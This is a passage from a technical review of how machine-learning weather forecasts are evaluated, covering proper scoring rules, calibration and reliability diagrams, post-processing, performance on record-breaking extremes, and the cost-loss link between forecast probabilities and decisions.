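Later work suggests that much of the imbalance came from the smoothing. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, repeated the wind checks on GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. After they smoothed ERA5 to match each model's effective resolution, all three were about as balanced as ERA5. But they tested only a single forecast step of 6 or 24 hours, so the result doesn't show whether the balance lasts for ten days.

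Newer ensemble models avoid most of the smoothing by training on a score for the whole ensemble. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind ECMWF's learned ensemble, compared ten-day wind forecasts from two versions of AIFS. The version trained on squared error had lost its fine detail, while individual members of the ensemble version showed no visible blurring. Ensemble training helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) found that in two Atlantic storms of 2025, Amy and Éowyn, ECMWF's learned models got the tracks right but smoothed the fronts and underestimated the strongest winds.

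### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Forecasters who state probabilities don't have to choose between a blurred average and a guess at one location. Evaluators need to grade these probabilities with a proper score, which gives forecasters their best expected result when they state the true probabilities.

The Brier score for $N$ forecasts is

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

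where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score of a forecast $p$ is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, which is lowest when $p = q$. Dropping the square would make the score improper. With a true probability of 30%, the expected value of $|p - o|$ is lowest at $p = 0$, so a forecaster who wanted the best score would say that the event never happens.

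For amounts, such as millimetres of rain, the usual proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$CRPS(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the amount will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the amount that fell. The term $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For an ensemble with members $x_1, \dots, x_M$, it becomes

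$$CRPS = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j - x_k|$$

The first part of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the ensemble members and the outcome. The second part is subtracted and grows with the members' spread, so a wrong forecast is penalized less if its members disagreed. With one member, the CRPS is the absolute error.

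For the rain at A or B, the scores are:

| Forecast | Mean squared error (mm²) | Average CRPS (mm) | What it indicates about more than 15 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm at both | 100 | 10 | will not happen |
| 20 mm at A, none at B | 200 | 10 | will happen at A |
| Ensemble: half the members put 20 mm at A, half at B | 100 (for the ensemble average) | 5 | 50% chance at each place |

The ensemble has half the CRPS of either single forecast, and it is the only one of the three that gives the correct probability of crossing the warning threshold. Training a model on the CRPS does not reward it for blurring its ensemble members.

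A single forecast should therefore also be labeled as either an average or one possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues argue that many comparisons between learned and physics-based models are unfair because the learned model's output estimates an average, while the physics-based forecast is one possible course. The average is a valid estimate, but nobody should read it as a plausible storm or compare it with a warning threshold.

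### When the training score is also the test score

Weather services used to calculate scores only after a forecast was finished, but many machine-learning models now train on the same scores that testers use to judge them. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), the choice of score can shape how a model behaves, with some scores leading to forecasts that are too smooth and others to forecasts of too much rain.

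A score used in training is therefore no longer an independent check. A good result on unseen weather is still real, because the model can't have memorised the answers. But training pushes a model to improve whatever the score measures, even if other qualities of the forecast get worse, and the same score can't detect this. Bröcker and colleagues list this possible circularity as an open question, and ask whether testing on a different score would put some models at an unfair disadvantage. That is a fair worry when developers are competing, but it matters less to a buyer, who needs a forecast that suits the decision.

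The second score has to measure something different from the first. Testing a CRPS-trained model on the Brier score provides little independent evidence, because the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores. In *IRENE* (2026), a study of rain forecasts up to two hours ahead over Italy, changing the score exposed a fault in an older learned model, DGMR. It looked competitive on absolute error at the longer lead times, but its low error had come from smoothing, and on the CRPS it was the worst of the models for almost its whole forecast range.

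### Calibration and how to read a reliability diagram

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecast that gives the long-term average chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated, but it won't help a farmer tell whether this week will be wetter or drier than usual.

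A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated forecasts are. The tester groups forecasts by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each group as a point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. Points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the event happened less often than stated, and one above it means more often. Overconfident forecasts produce a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right.

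The reader should also check how many forecasts each point is based on. With 20 independent forecasts of 30%, the observed share will typically differ from 30% by about 10 percentage points through chance alone.

A forecast can score well and still state wrong probabilities. Suppose it rains on half of 200 days, and a model can tell a wetter weather pattern from a drier one:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed share |
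|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The model's Brier score is 0.21. A forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, so the model's skill relative to that forecast is 16%. Yet it rains on one in four of the days when the model forecasts a 10% chance of rain. A farmer who would postpone spraying at a 20% chance would spray on all 100 of those days, and rain would wash the chemicals off on 25 of them. Changing the two forecast probabilities to 75% and 25% would lower the Brier score to 0.1875 and raise the skill to 25% without improving the underlying weather model.

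This happens with real forecasts too. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that some learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based one on proper scores for record heat, even though their probabilities were too high or too low overall. NeuralGCM's raw monsoon-onset forecasts, described earlier, were also overconfident.

### How well calibrated the learned ensembles are

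The evidence on everyday temperature forecasts conflicts. Wessel and colleagues found that both of Google's machine-learning ensembles were well calibrated over land in 2022, except that WeatherGen's most uncertain forecasts had slightly too little spread. ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble was overconfident. A calibrated ensemble's spread is about equal to its typical error, but the spread of ECMWF's ensemble was only 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times and about 88% at five days.

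*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for GenCast, NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS ENS. It measures how often the outcome fell within the range that should contain it 90% of the time, for temperature near the ground and 12-hour rain in 2022–2024. At five days, the ranges were mostly too narrow. The worst places differed by model. For temperature, they included India and the Andes for GenCast and central Africa for AIFS ENS. A few ranges were too wide, including some of NeuralGCM's for rain.

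WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, so the two studies disagree about essentially the same model. Wessel and colleagues checked it against the ECMWF analyses it starts from, whereas Asch and colleagues used ERA5, which is a harder test for a model that starts from those analyses. Results for all land combined can also hide places where the ranges are too narrow if the ranges are too wide elsewhere.

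Ensemble size may explain some of the shortfall. Asch and colleagues ran AIFS ENS with 25 members and estimated the ends of each range by interpolating between members. With the most common interpolation method, a 90% range from a perfectly calibrated ensemble would contain the outcome only about 83% of the time for an ensemble of 25 and about 87% for one of 51. Users who take a 90% range straight from a small ensemble will also get one that is too narrow.

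Rain forecasts have been tested less than temperature and wind forecasts, according to a review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), and the results are less encouraging. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared two ways of training HRRRCast, a learned regional model. The ensemble trained on the CRPS was better calibrated for most variables, while the one that used diffusion, which turns random noise into a weather map step by step, produced sharper and more coherent storms. Both had too little spread for rain. For storms in the next three hours, *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) found that NowcastNet, a learned ensemble, was "dramatically overconfident" at every threshold and lead time, and that the paper's own model, StormScope, was better calibrated.

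A ministry needs a reliability diagram for the rain amount, region and lead time it will use, because a learned ensemble's rain probabilities may be wrong even if its temperature probabilities are right.

### What post-processing repairs

Wrong probabilities are often easier to fix than a wrong forecast. A common method, ensemble model output statistics, uses past errors to adjust the ensemble's average and spread, then fits a standard curve to them. It improved calibration in most of Asch and colleagues' tests.

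Their own method, online conformal prediction, keeps adjusting its ranges while the forecasts are in use. It widens later ranges by nine small steps when an outcome falls outside a 90% range, and narrows them by one step when the outcome falls inside. These changes balance when one outcome in ten falls outside, so over time the ranges capture about 90% of outcomes, whatever the shape of the model's errors. Averaged over the globe, the share of outcomes captured came within one percentage point of 90% in days.

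Correcting the ranges from too narrow to about right hardly changed the CRPS, so the correction did not reduce accuracy by that measure. But someone who looked only at the CRPS would not have known that the ranges had been too narrow or that they had been corrected.

The repair has limits:

- It guarantees the right share of outcomes over the long run, but not on each kind of day. Ranges for extreme heat improved without becoming reliable, and those for extreme rain improved only slightly.
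- It needs a steady supply of outcomes. Daily rain provides one every day, but monsoon onset only one a year.
- It adjusts the width of the range but leaves any bias in place, such as a forecast that is always too wet.

Small ensembles can also distort the correction. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) shows that tuning a correction on the ordinary CRPS with few members tends to leave too little spread, while tuning it on the version adjusted for ensemble size can produce too much. A tester should therefore redraw the reliability diagram after correction, using data that weren't used to tune it.

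### Does physical realism matter if the probabilities are right?

A farmer deciding whether to spray needs to know the chance of rain on one field on one day. If that probability is calibrated and informative, the farmer doesn't need the forecast's winds over the Atlantic to obey geostrophic balance. Bonavita concedes that physical consistency is not crucial for some users and that learned models could serve them well.

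The objection is right for decisions like this one, but many others depend on several places or days at once. Suppose a river below A and B floods if they receive 30 mm together. In the ensemble described earlier, every member puts 20 mm at one place or the other, so the total is always 20 mm and the river doesn't flood. In a second ensemble, half the members put 20 mm at both places and half put none at either. It gives the same 50% chance and the same CRPS at each place, but it also gives a 50% chance of a flood that can't happen.

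Post-processing can break the links between places and variables, even in an ensemble that had them right. Asch and colleagues correct each place and variable separately, and they warn that this breaks the links. Methods exist to restore them, but the guarantee on the ranges then no longer holds. The same problem arises across days, because the chance of a ten-day dry spell can't be worked out from ten separate daily probabilities.

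Physical checks can also give some reason to trust a model in weather that nobody has tested it on. Bröcker and colleagues call physical balance an "acquired trait" in learned models, with no guarantee that it will hold in unusual conditions. One example is hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that one released model, run far beyond its normal range, drifted out of this balance before it failed. That is weak evidence against ordinary forecasts, because over the first ten days deterministic learned models are at least as close to the balance as ERA5. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) reports that building the balance into a model improved several measures of performance, mainly from seven to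 ten days ahead.

Developers can run such checks with tools like *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), which measures how far a model's forecasts depart from these balances. A water manager can test more directly by adding up each member's rain over the whole river basin and drawing the reliability diagram for the total.

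## Record-breaking and rare weather

A reliability diagram needs many cases, but the most damaging weather is rare, and some of it has never happened before where it strikes. Learned models train on about four decades of past weather, so there is reason to doubt their forecasts of weather more extreme than any in that record. The equations in a physics-based model work the same way at 45°C as at 35°C, even in a place where 45°C has never been measured.

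*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that doubts about AI forecasts of such events are justified. Six months later, two other groups found that machine-learning ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The studies used different kinds of forecast, scored them differently and checked them against different data, which explains most of the disagreement.

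Earlier evidence came from single events and was mixed. Zhang and colleagues note that learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution deterministic forecast, on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* found that learned models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh in the 2023 humid heatwave. The models also lacked some of the variables needed to assess the health risk.

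### A test on broken records

Zhang and colleagues found the most extreme temperatures and winds in ERA5 for 1979–2017, for each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any 2020 value beyond these limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared HRES with five deterministic learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, and operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

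Across all weather in 2020, the machine-learning models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed after five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

The learned models forecast fewer records than occurred, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

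The number of records makes the test look larger than it was, because one heatwave can break the record in thousands of neighbouring cells, twice a day for a week. Zhang and colleagues got the same ranking when they kept only the largest record per month in each cell, but they left the overlap between neighbouring cells for future work.

They also found that the learned models tended to forecast the same records, and suggest that the models share errors from their common training data. If so, this supports the earlier concern about agencies that buy a second forecast from a similar model as a check. But forecasts with any skill will agree to some extent, because they predict the same weather.

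### Why a perfect forecast looks too low on record days

Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The record will fall on about 16% of such days. If a tester looks only at those days, the average temperature is

$$E[Y \mid Y > r] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

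Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $r$ the record. $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$, and $\Phi(a)$ is the area to its left. With these numbers, the average temperature on record-breaking days is about 41°C, so a forecast of 38°C looks 3 degrees too low, even though it was the best possible single estimate of the mean. On the other 84% of days the forecast is about 0.6 degrees too high, and over all days the errors cancel.

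The apparent error grows as the tester keeps only more extreme days:

| Days kept | Share of all such days | Average temperature | Apparent error of a 38°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | 3.1°C too low |
| Above 41°C | 7% | 41.9°C | 3.9°C too low |
| Above 42°C | 2% | 42.7°C | 4.7°C too low |
| Above 43°C | 0.6% | 43.6°C | 5.6°C too low |

The error increases by almost the same amount with each degree. This looks much like the pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to a cap, but the forecast in this example has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for any ideal forecast of the mean, keeping only outcomes above a threshold produces underprediction, and raising the threshold can't reduce it. They add that real data mix many forecast situations, so the result doesn't predict the exact shape of a real curve.

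Testing forecasts only on extreme days rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who always predicted 41°C would have a typical error of 0.9 degrees on the record days, compared with 3.2 for the honest forecast. Over all days, the typical error would be 3.6 degrees for the exaggerated forecast and 2.0 for the honest one.

Selecting record days makes every model's forecasts look too low, so it doesn't by itself explain why the learned models did worse than HRES. The learned models' shortfall is larger because training on squared error shrinks their forecasts toward normal. For example, on days when the temperature is 3 standard deviations above normal, a forecast that varies as much as the weather and has a correlation of 0.9 with it averages 2.7 standard deviations above normal. Training on squared error would shrink that forecast by a tenth,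 to 2.43, which nearly doubles the shortfall from 0.3 to 0.57.

Wessel and colleagues therefore object to comparing such models with HRES, which isn't shrunk in this way. On record-breaking days in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to the lack of shrinkage, but that explanation seems incomplete, because a randomly chosen member of a good ensemble also isn't shrunk and would be warmer than the ensemble average on only about half of those days. HRES probably had another advantage, such as its finer grid, or was generally warmer.

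### The check against selection, and the critics' answer

Zhang and colleagues tested for the forecaster's dilemma by comparing precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that a model had forecast. Exaggerating extremes raises a model's recall but lowers its precision. HRES had better precision at the same recall for all three kinds of record.

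Another comparison used only the cases in which HRES and operational GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. This avoids selecting cases by outcome, but it leaves far fewer cases and covers only one of the five learned versions. The result is stronger than it first appears, because this version of GraphCast had been fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016–2021, which included the test year and should have helped it.

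Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check for 2020 on a coarser grid, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi started from ERA5. In 1,716 cases, GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record two days ahead. GraphCast's typical error in these cases was smaller than HRES's when measured against ERA5 (1.07°C versus 1.31°C) but larger when measured against ECMWF's own analysis (1.09°C versus 0.90°C). Choosing cases by the forecast therefore removes one problem, but the result still depends on the reference used for verification.

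The same reversal appears when the test is on records that actually occurred. These are typical errors two days ahead, on records identified in ERA5:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against ECMWF's analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
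| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES is the worst of the four models when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against ECMWF's analysis, although the forecasts and days are the same. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis, which in the table means comparing 0.87°C for HRES with about 1.4°C for the others. They also scored HRES and the operational variants against the same ECMWF analysis. HRES again did best, but that analysis is the reference closest to HRES's own starting point.

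For wind, HRES has the smallest error in both columns, so the evidence that the deterministic learned models are weaker on records is stronger for wind than for heat. This weakness still depends on how the cases are chosen. When HRES and the learned model compared with it both forecast a wind record, the learned models had smaller errors against ERA5 and mixed results against the analysis.

### Scores that include the days without a record

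A fairer test scores every day and counts only the part of the forecast above the threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by starting the integral in the ordinary CRPS at the record $r$:

$$twCRPS_r(F, y) = \int_{r}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

For an ensemble, the tester raises every forecast or observed value below the record to the record, then computes the ordinary CRPS. Suppose the record is 40°C and four members forecast 37, 39, 41 and 43°C. They become 40, 40, 41 and 43. If the temperature reaches 42°C, the score is 0.875. If it stays below 40°C, the score is 0.375, whether the day was mild or nearly a record. A forecaster who always says 42°C scores a perfect 0 on that record day but 2 on every day without a record, so exaggerating no longer improves the overall score. The tester must set the threshold from past data, before seeing the outcomes.

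This score needs probabilities, which deterministic models don't supply. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert and colleagues create them with isotonic distributional regression, the correction used on the East African rain forecasts. If a model forecasts 37°C before most 40°C days, the correction gives a higher probability of 40°C when the model forecasts 37°C. The score therefore doesn't penalize a model for being consistently too cool, as long as its higher forecasts still go with hotter days.

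After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records in 2020 for every variable and lead time tested, including heat, cold, wind and rain. The models ranked almost the same on records as on ordinary weather. This suggests the deterministic learned models' forecasts contained useful information about extremes even when their raw values were too low.

The result shows potential, but no agency could have issued those forecasts, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 2020 data on which they tested it. When they fit it to earlier years instead, the correction can only produce values that have already occurred. It therefore gives a new record a probability of zero, and every model gets the same score on records. A weather service would need a correction that can produce values beyond the past range, and the full advantage might not remain with it.

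A parallel study of 2022 by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues helps to reconcile the two sides. They started HRES and operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora from the same analyses and scored them all against those analyses. As they summarise it, a test on observed records alone favoured HRES. On the threshold-weighted score after correction, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The learned models erred mostly by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. A warning service that uses a deterministic learned model without correcting it should therefore expect missed records.

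### Learned ensembles on record heat

Ensembles produce probabilities directly, so they can be tested without this extra step. Wessel and colleagues scored each ensemble's probabilities of record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 24% relative to ECMWF's raw ensemble, and WeatherGen had 21%. ECMWF's ensemble had a skill of 14% after ordinary statistical correction, so WeatherNext 2's skill relative to the corrected version was about 12%.

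Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's raw ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Forecasters who relied on the raw ensemble would have had no hint of these records. But this comparison also covers only days when a record fell, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed 9–16% of the records, partly because it forecast records too often, by about 40% at a three-day lead time. The Brier skill is better evidence because it accounts for false alarms.

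The advantage was smaller at weather stations. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 stations, using each station's own past records. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of either learned ensemble, while 62–63% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble. An emergency planner who treats the hottest member of a learned ensemble as the worst case would therefore underestimate the heat in about half of the records. The forecasts were for whole grid cells and were not corrected for local conditions. Such a correction might reduce the share of records missed.

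Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested forecasts for 2022, using four learned ensembles, a coarser grid and records from 1979–2021. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles had 18–34% less error on the threshold-weighted score than ECMWF's ensemble for heat records and 34–41% less for cold records. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

They then raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on the year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly extreme at each place. For heat two days ahead, the advantage grew to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. This is weak evidence against a cap, because only 28 grid-cell cases in the whole year were that extreme, and most of the gain came from days when no such heat occurred but ECMWF's ensemble gave it too much probability. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution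 scored 18% worse than ECMWF's.

Fewer false alarms are useful, especially to a city that opens cooling centres or closes schools when it expects extreme heat. But they don't show that a model can predict how hot the worst day will be. The evidence is better for cold. In 203 cases where the temperature fell far below the old record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted error was about half that of ECMWF's ensemble.

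The gains for wind were less consistent. Two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles beat ECMWF's by 16–19% at the record threshold. The exception was GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, which had 29% more error. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast had fallen about 5% behind ECMWF's ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every threshold and lead time tested. A buyer who wants warnings of extreme wind should ask for results on wind, not heat, at the relevant lead time.

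### Does ECMWF's ensemble forecast too many records or too few?

The two October studies seem to contradict each other about heat records. Wessel and colleagues report a ratio of 1.48 for ECMWF's ensemble and conclude that it forecast too few, while Van Velthoven and colleagues report a ratio of 8.31 and conclude that it forecast too many.

Part of the confusion is that the two ratios are calculated in opposite directions. The 1.48 is the number of records observed divided by the number forecast, while the 8.31 is the number forecast divided by the number observed. Calculated the second way, 1.48 becomes 0.68. The ratios still disagree, but they describe different events. The 0.68 covers all heat records three days ahead, while the 8.31 covers only the 28 cases far beyond the record, two days ahead. The ensemble's probabilities for these extremes added up to roughly 230 cases out of nearly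 five million, so a warm bias in a few places could have produced most of the excess.

The studies also defined records differently. Wessel and colleagues kept separate records for each hour, so an unusually warm night could set a record. The three-day forecasts were for midnight UTC, which is night over most land, and ECMWF's ensemble underpredicted records much more at night than by day. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one record per month for midnight and noon together, which night-time temperatures will seldom break.

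The two studies also used different references, but this probably isn't the main reason their results differ. ECMWF's analysis, the main reference for Wessel and colleagues, contained 21 far-beyond-record cases over land, and ERA5 contained 28. The ensemble would have forecast too many such cases by either reference. Rerunning each test with the other study's definition would show how much each difference contributes, but neither group did this.

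The ranking of models can depend on which dataset is used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, ECMWF's ensemble beat the two learned ensembles on the Brier score for records at 72 hours, though not at 84. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5 in 2020 but did worst of all against the analysis. Each learned ensemble did best against the data it had been trained or fine-tuned on, so the station results deserve more weight than either gridded comparison.

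### Local records and weather that is new everywhere

In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time, but the training data for a global model already included thousands of 40°C days from elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions from another region in the training data. Success on local records therefore doesn't prove that a model can forecast conditions that appear nowhere in that data.

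Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this directly by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained FourCastNet, an early deterministic model, on several versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015:

- the full data;
- the data without any moment at which tropical air pressure fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5;
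- the data with a quarter of the moments removed at random but all the strong storms kept;
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic only, or in the western Pacific only.

Each version of the model was trained five times and tested on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023. The version trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather and storm tracks about as well as the others, but its storms stopped strengthening near the limit of its training data. Their central pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 storm in ERA5 is below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign in the forecast that anything was wrong.

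The model trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well as the one trained on all of it, so the smaller dataset did not cause the failure. Selection by outcome doesn't explain it either, because every version was tested on the same storms. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a real limit than the growing errors on record-breaking weather, but it covers only one older model and one kind of weather.

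Models trained on strong storms in other oceans did much better. When trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, FourCastNet still predicted strengthening in all the storms tested there, and matched the full model on 3 of 13. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because those storms get their energy differently. A learned model can apparently apply what it learned in one region to another if the physics is similar. It is therefore useful for a ministry to check whether comparable weather has occurred anywhere in the training data, as well as whether it would break the local record.

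Nath (2026), in *More extreme weather is coming*, argues that machine-learning models have not been properly tested on extremes in a changing climate. Nath calls for standard test procedures and proposes withholding a set of "iconic" events from training, such as the 1987 storm in southern England and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Events would qualify if they were records or highly unusual, regardless of how well they were forecast. This would make it harder to choose events that suit one model.

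The proposal would provide a cleaner test than most models now get, but if the withheld storms are the strongest ones, the model may lose the ability to forecast such storms, as FourCastNet did. Developers could train one version without the events for testing and another with them for daily use, though the tested model would differ slightly from the one in use. The test set would also need ordinary days and near misses to check for false alarms. Nath also wants models to alert a forecaster when conditions are far from their training data. Such an alert could have caught the failure on Hurricane Lee.

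### Extreme rain, storm intensity and more than one year

Extreme rain matters most for floods and many farm decisions, but these studies cover it least. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable, and neither October study included it. Biegert and colleagues did include rain, and GraphCast scored best, but they used ERA5 as the truth and grid cells about 170 km across at the equator. A cloudburst that floods one valley barely changes the average over a cell that large. In India, as described earlier, learned models predicted too few days with more than 50 mm of rain when tested against rain gauges. Flood agencies still need a test that compares learned ensembles' forecasts of extreme rain with gauge readings for every day of the season.

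Machine-learning models forecast the position of tropical cyclones much better than their strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of the hurricane-strength storms of 2025. WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms the researchers could score. But WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Fine-tuning on ECMWF's analyses had not corrected this, and the predicted storms still resembled the weaker ones in ERA5.

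The storms in the machine-learning forecasts were otherwise realistic. Stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as closely as in ECMWF's analysis, so a correction for strength might work well. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that they tested only storms known to have formed, so their results don't account for false alarms. They also cite another benchmark, covering different models and seasons, in which a US physics-based ensemble beat machine-learning ensembles on storm tracks.

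The studies of records also cover short periods. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 2018 and 2020, and both groups that favour learned ensembles tested them mainly on 2022. Many of the records in their results come from the same few heatwaves. At three days ahead, WeatherGen's skill on record heat was 21% worldwide but only 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. One year of data is too little to tell whether that is a lasting weakness or the result of a few events.

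An agency can get more test cases by using a lower threshold, such as the hottest 1% of days, but it needs to check that skill holds up as the threshold rises. For heat in 2022, WeatherNext 2's Brier skill at three days was 23% for the hottest tenth of temperatures and 24% for records, so testing at the lower threshold would have given a good estimate of its skill on records. For wind ten days ahead, the same model beat ECMWF's ensemble at the old record speed but lost to it at higher speeds, so a test on moderately strong winds would have given a buyer too much confidence.

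## When a more accurate forecast leads to a better decision

Accuracy and skill are measured by comparing forecasts with the weather that occurred. Value is how much better off people are when they act on a forecast than they would have been without it. A skilful forecast may have no value to someone who would make the same choice without it.

### The cost-loss rule

The cost-loss rule is the simplest link between a probability and a decision. Suppose that protection against a harmful event costs $C$ and avoids a loss of $L$. People who protect themselves pay $C$ whatever happens. People who don't have an expected loss of $pL$, where $p$ is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when

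$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A farmer is deciding whether to plant after the first rains. Waiting costs 10 because it shortens the growing season. If the farmer plants now and the rain stops, the seedlings die and the farmer loses 50. The threshold is 10/50, so the farmer should wait if the chance that the rain stops is above 20%.

If the true chance is 30% but the forecast gives 10%, the farmer plants, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, instead of paying 10 to wait. A forecast of 60% would be further from the true chance, but it would lead the farmer to wait, which is the right choice at 30%.

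A neighbour with hardier seed would lose only 25, so the neighbour's threshold is 40%. At a true chance of 30%, the neighbour should plant, because planting has an expected loss of 7.5 and waiting costs 10. If the agriculture ministry tells everyone to wait, the neighbour is worse off by 2.5 on average. If it tells everyone to plant, the first farmer is worse off by 5 on average. If it sends the probability instead, both can choose correctly.

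The rule treats one loss of 50 as equal to five losses of 10. A family with no savings may find the single loss much worse, so it could reasonably wait even when the chance is well below 20%.

### Skill without value

Suppose the early rains stop in 30% of seasons. A forecaster can sort the seasons into two equally common kinds, one with a 10% chance that the rains stop and one with a 50% chance. Forecasts of 10% and 50% are then perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 30% every year, so their skill is 19%.

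The table shows what this forecast is worth to four farmers who can all wait at a cost of 10:

| Loss if the rain stops | Threshold | Average cost without the forecast | Average cost with it | Gain | Gain from a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 (always waits) | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 (always waits) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 25 | 40% | 7.5 (always plants) | 6.25 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
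| 15 | 67% | 4.5 (always plants) | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

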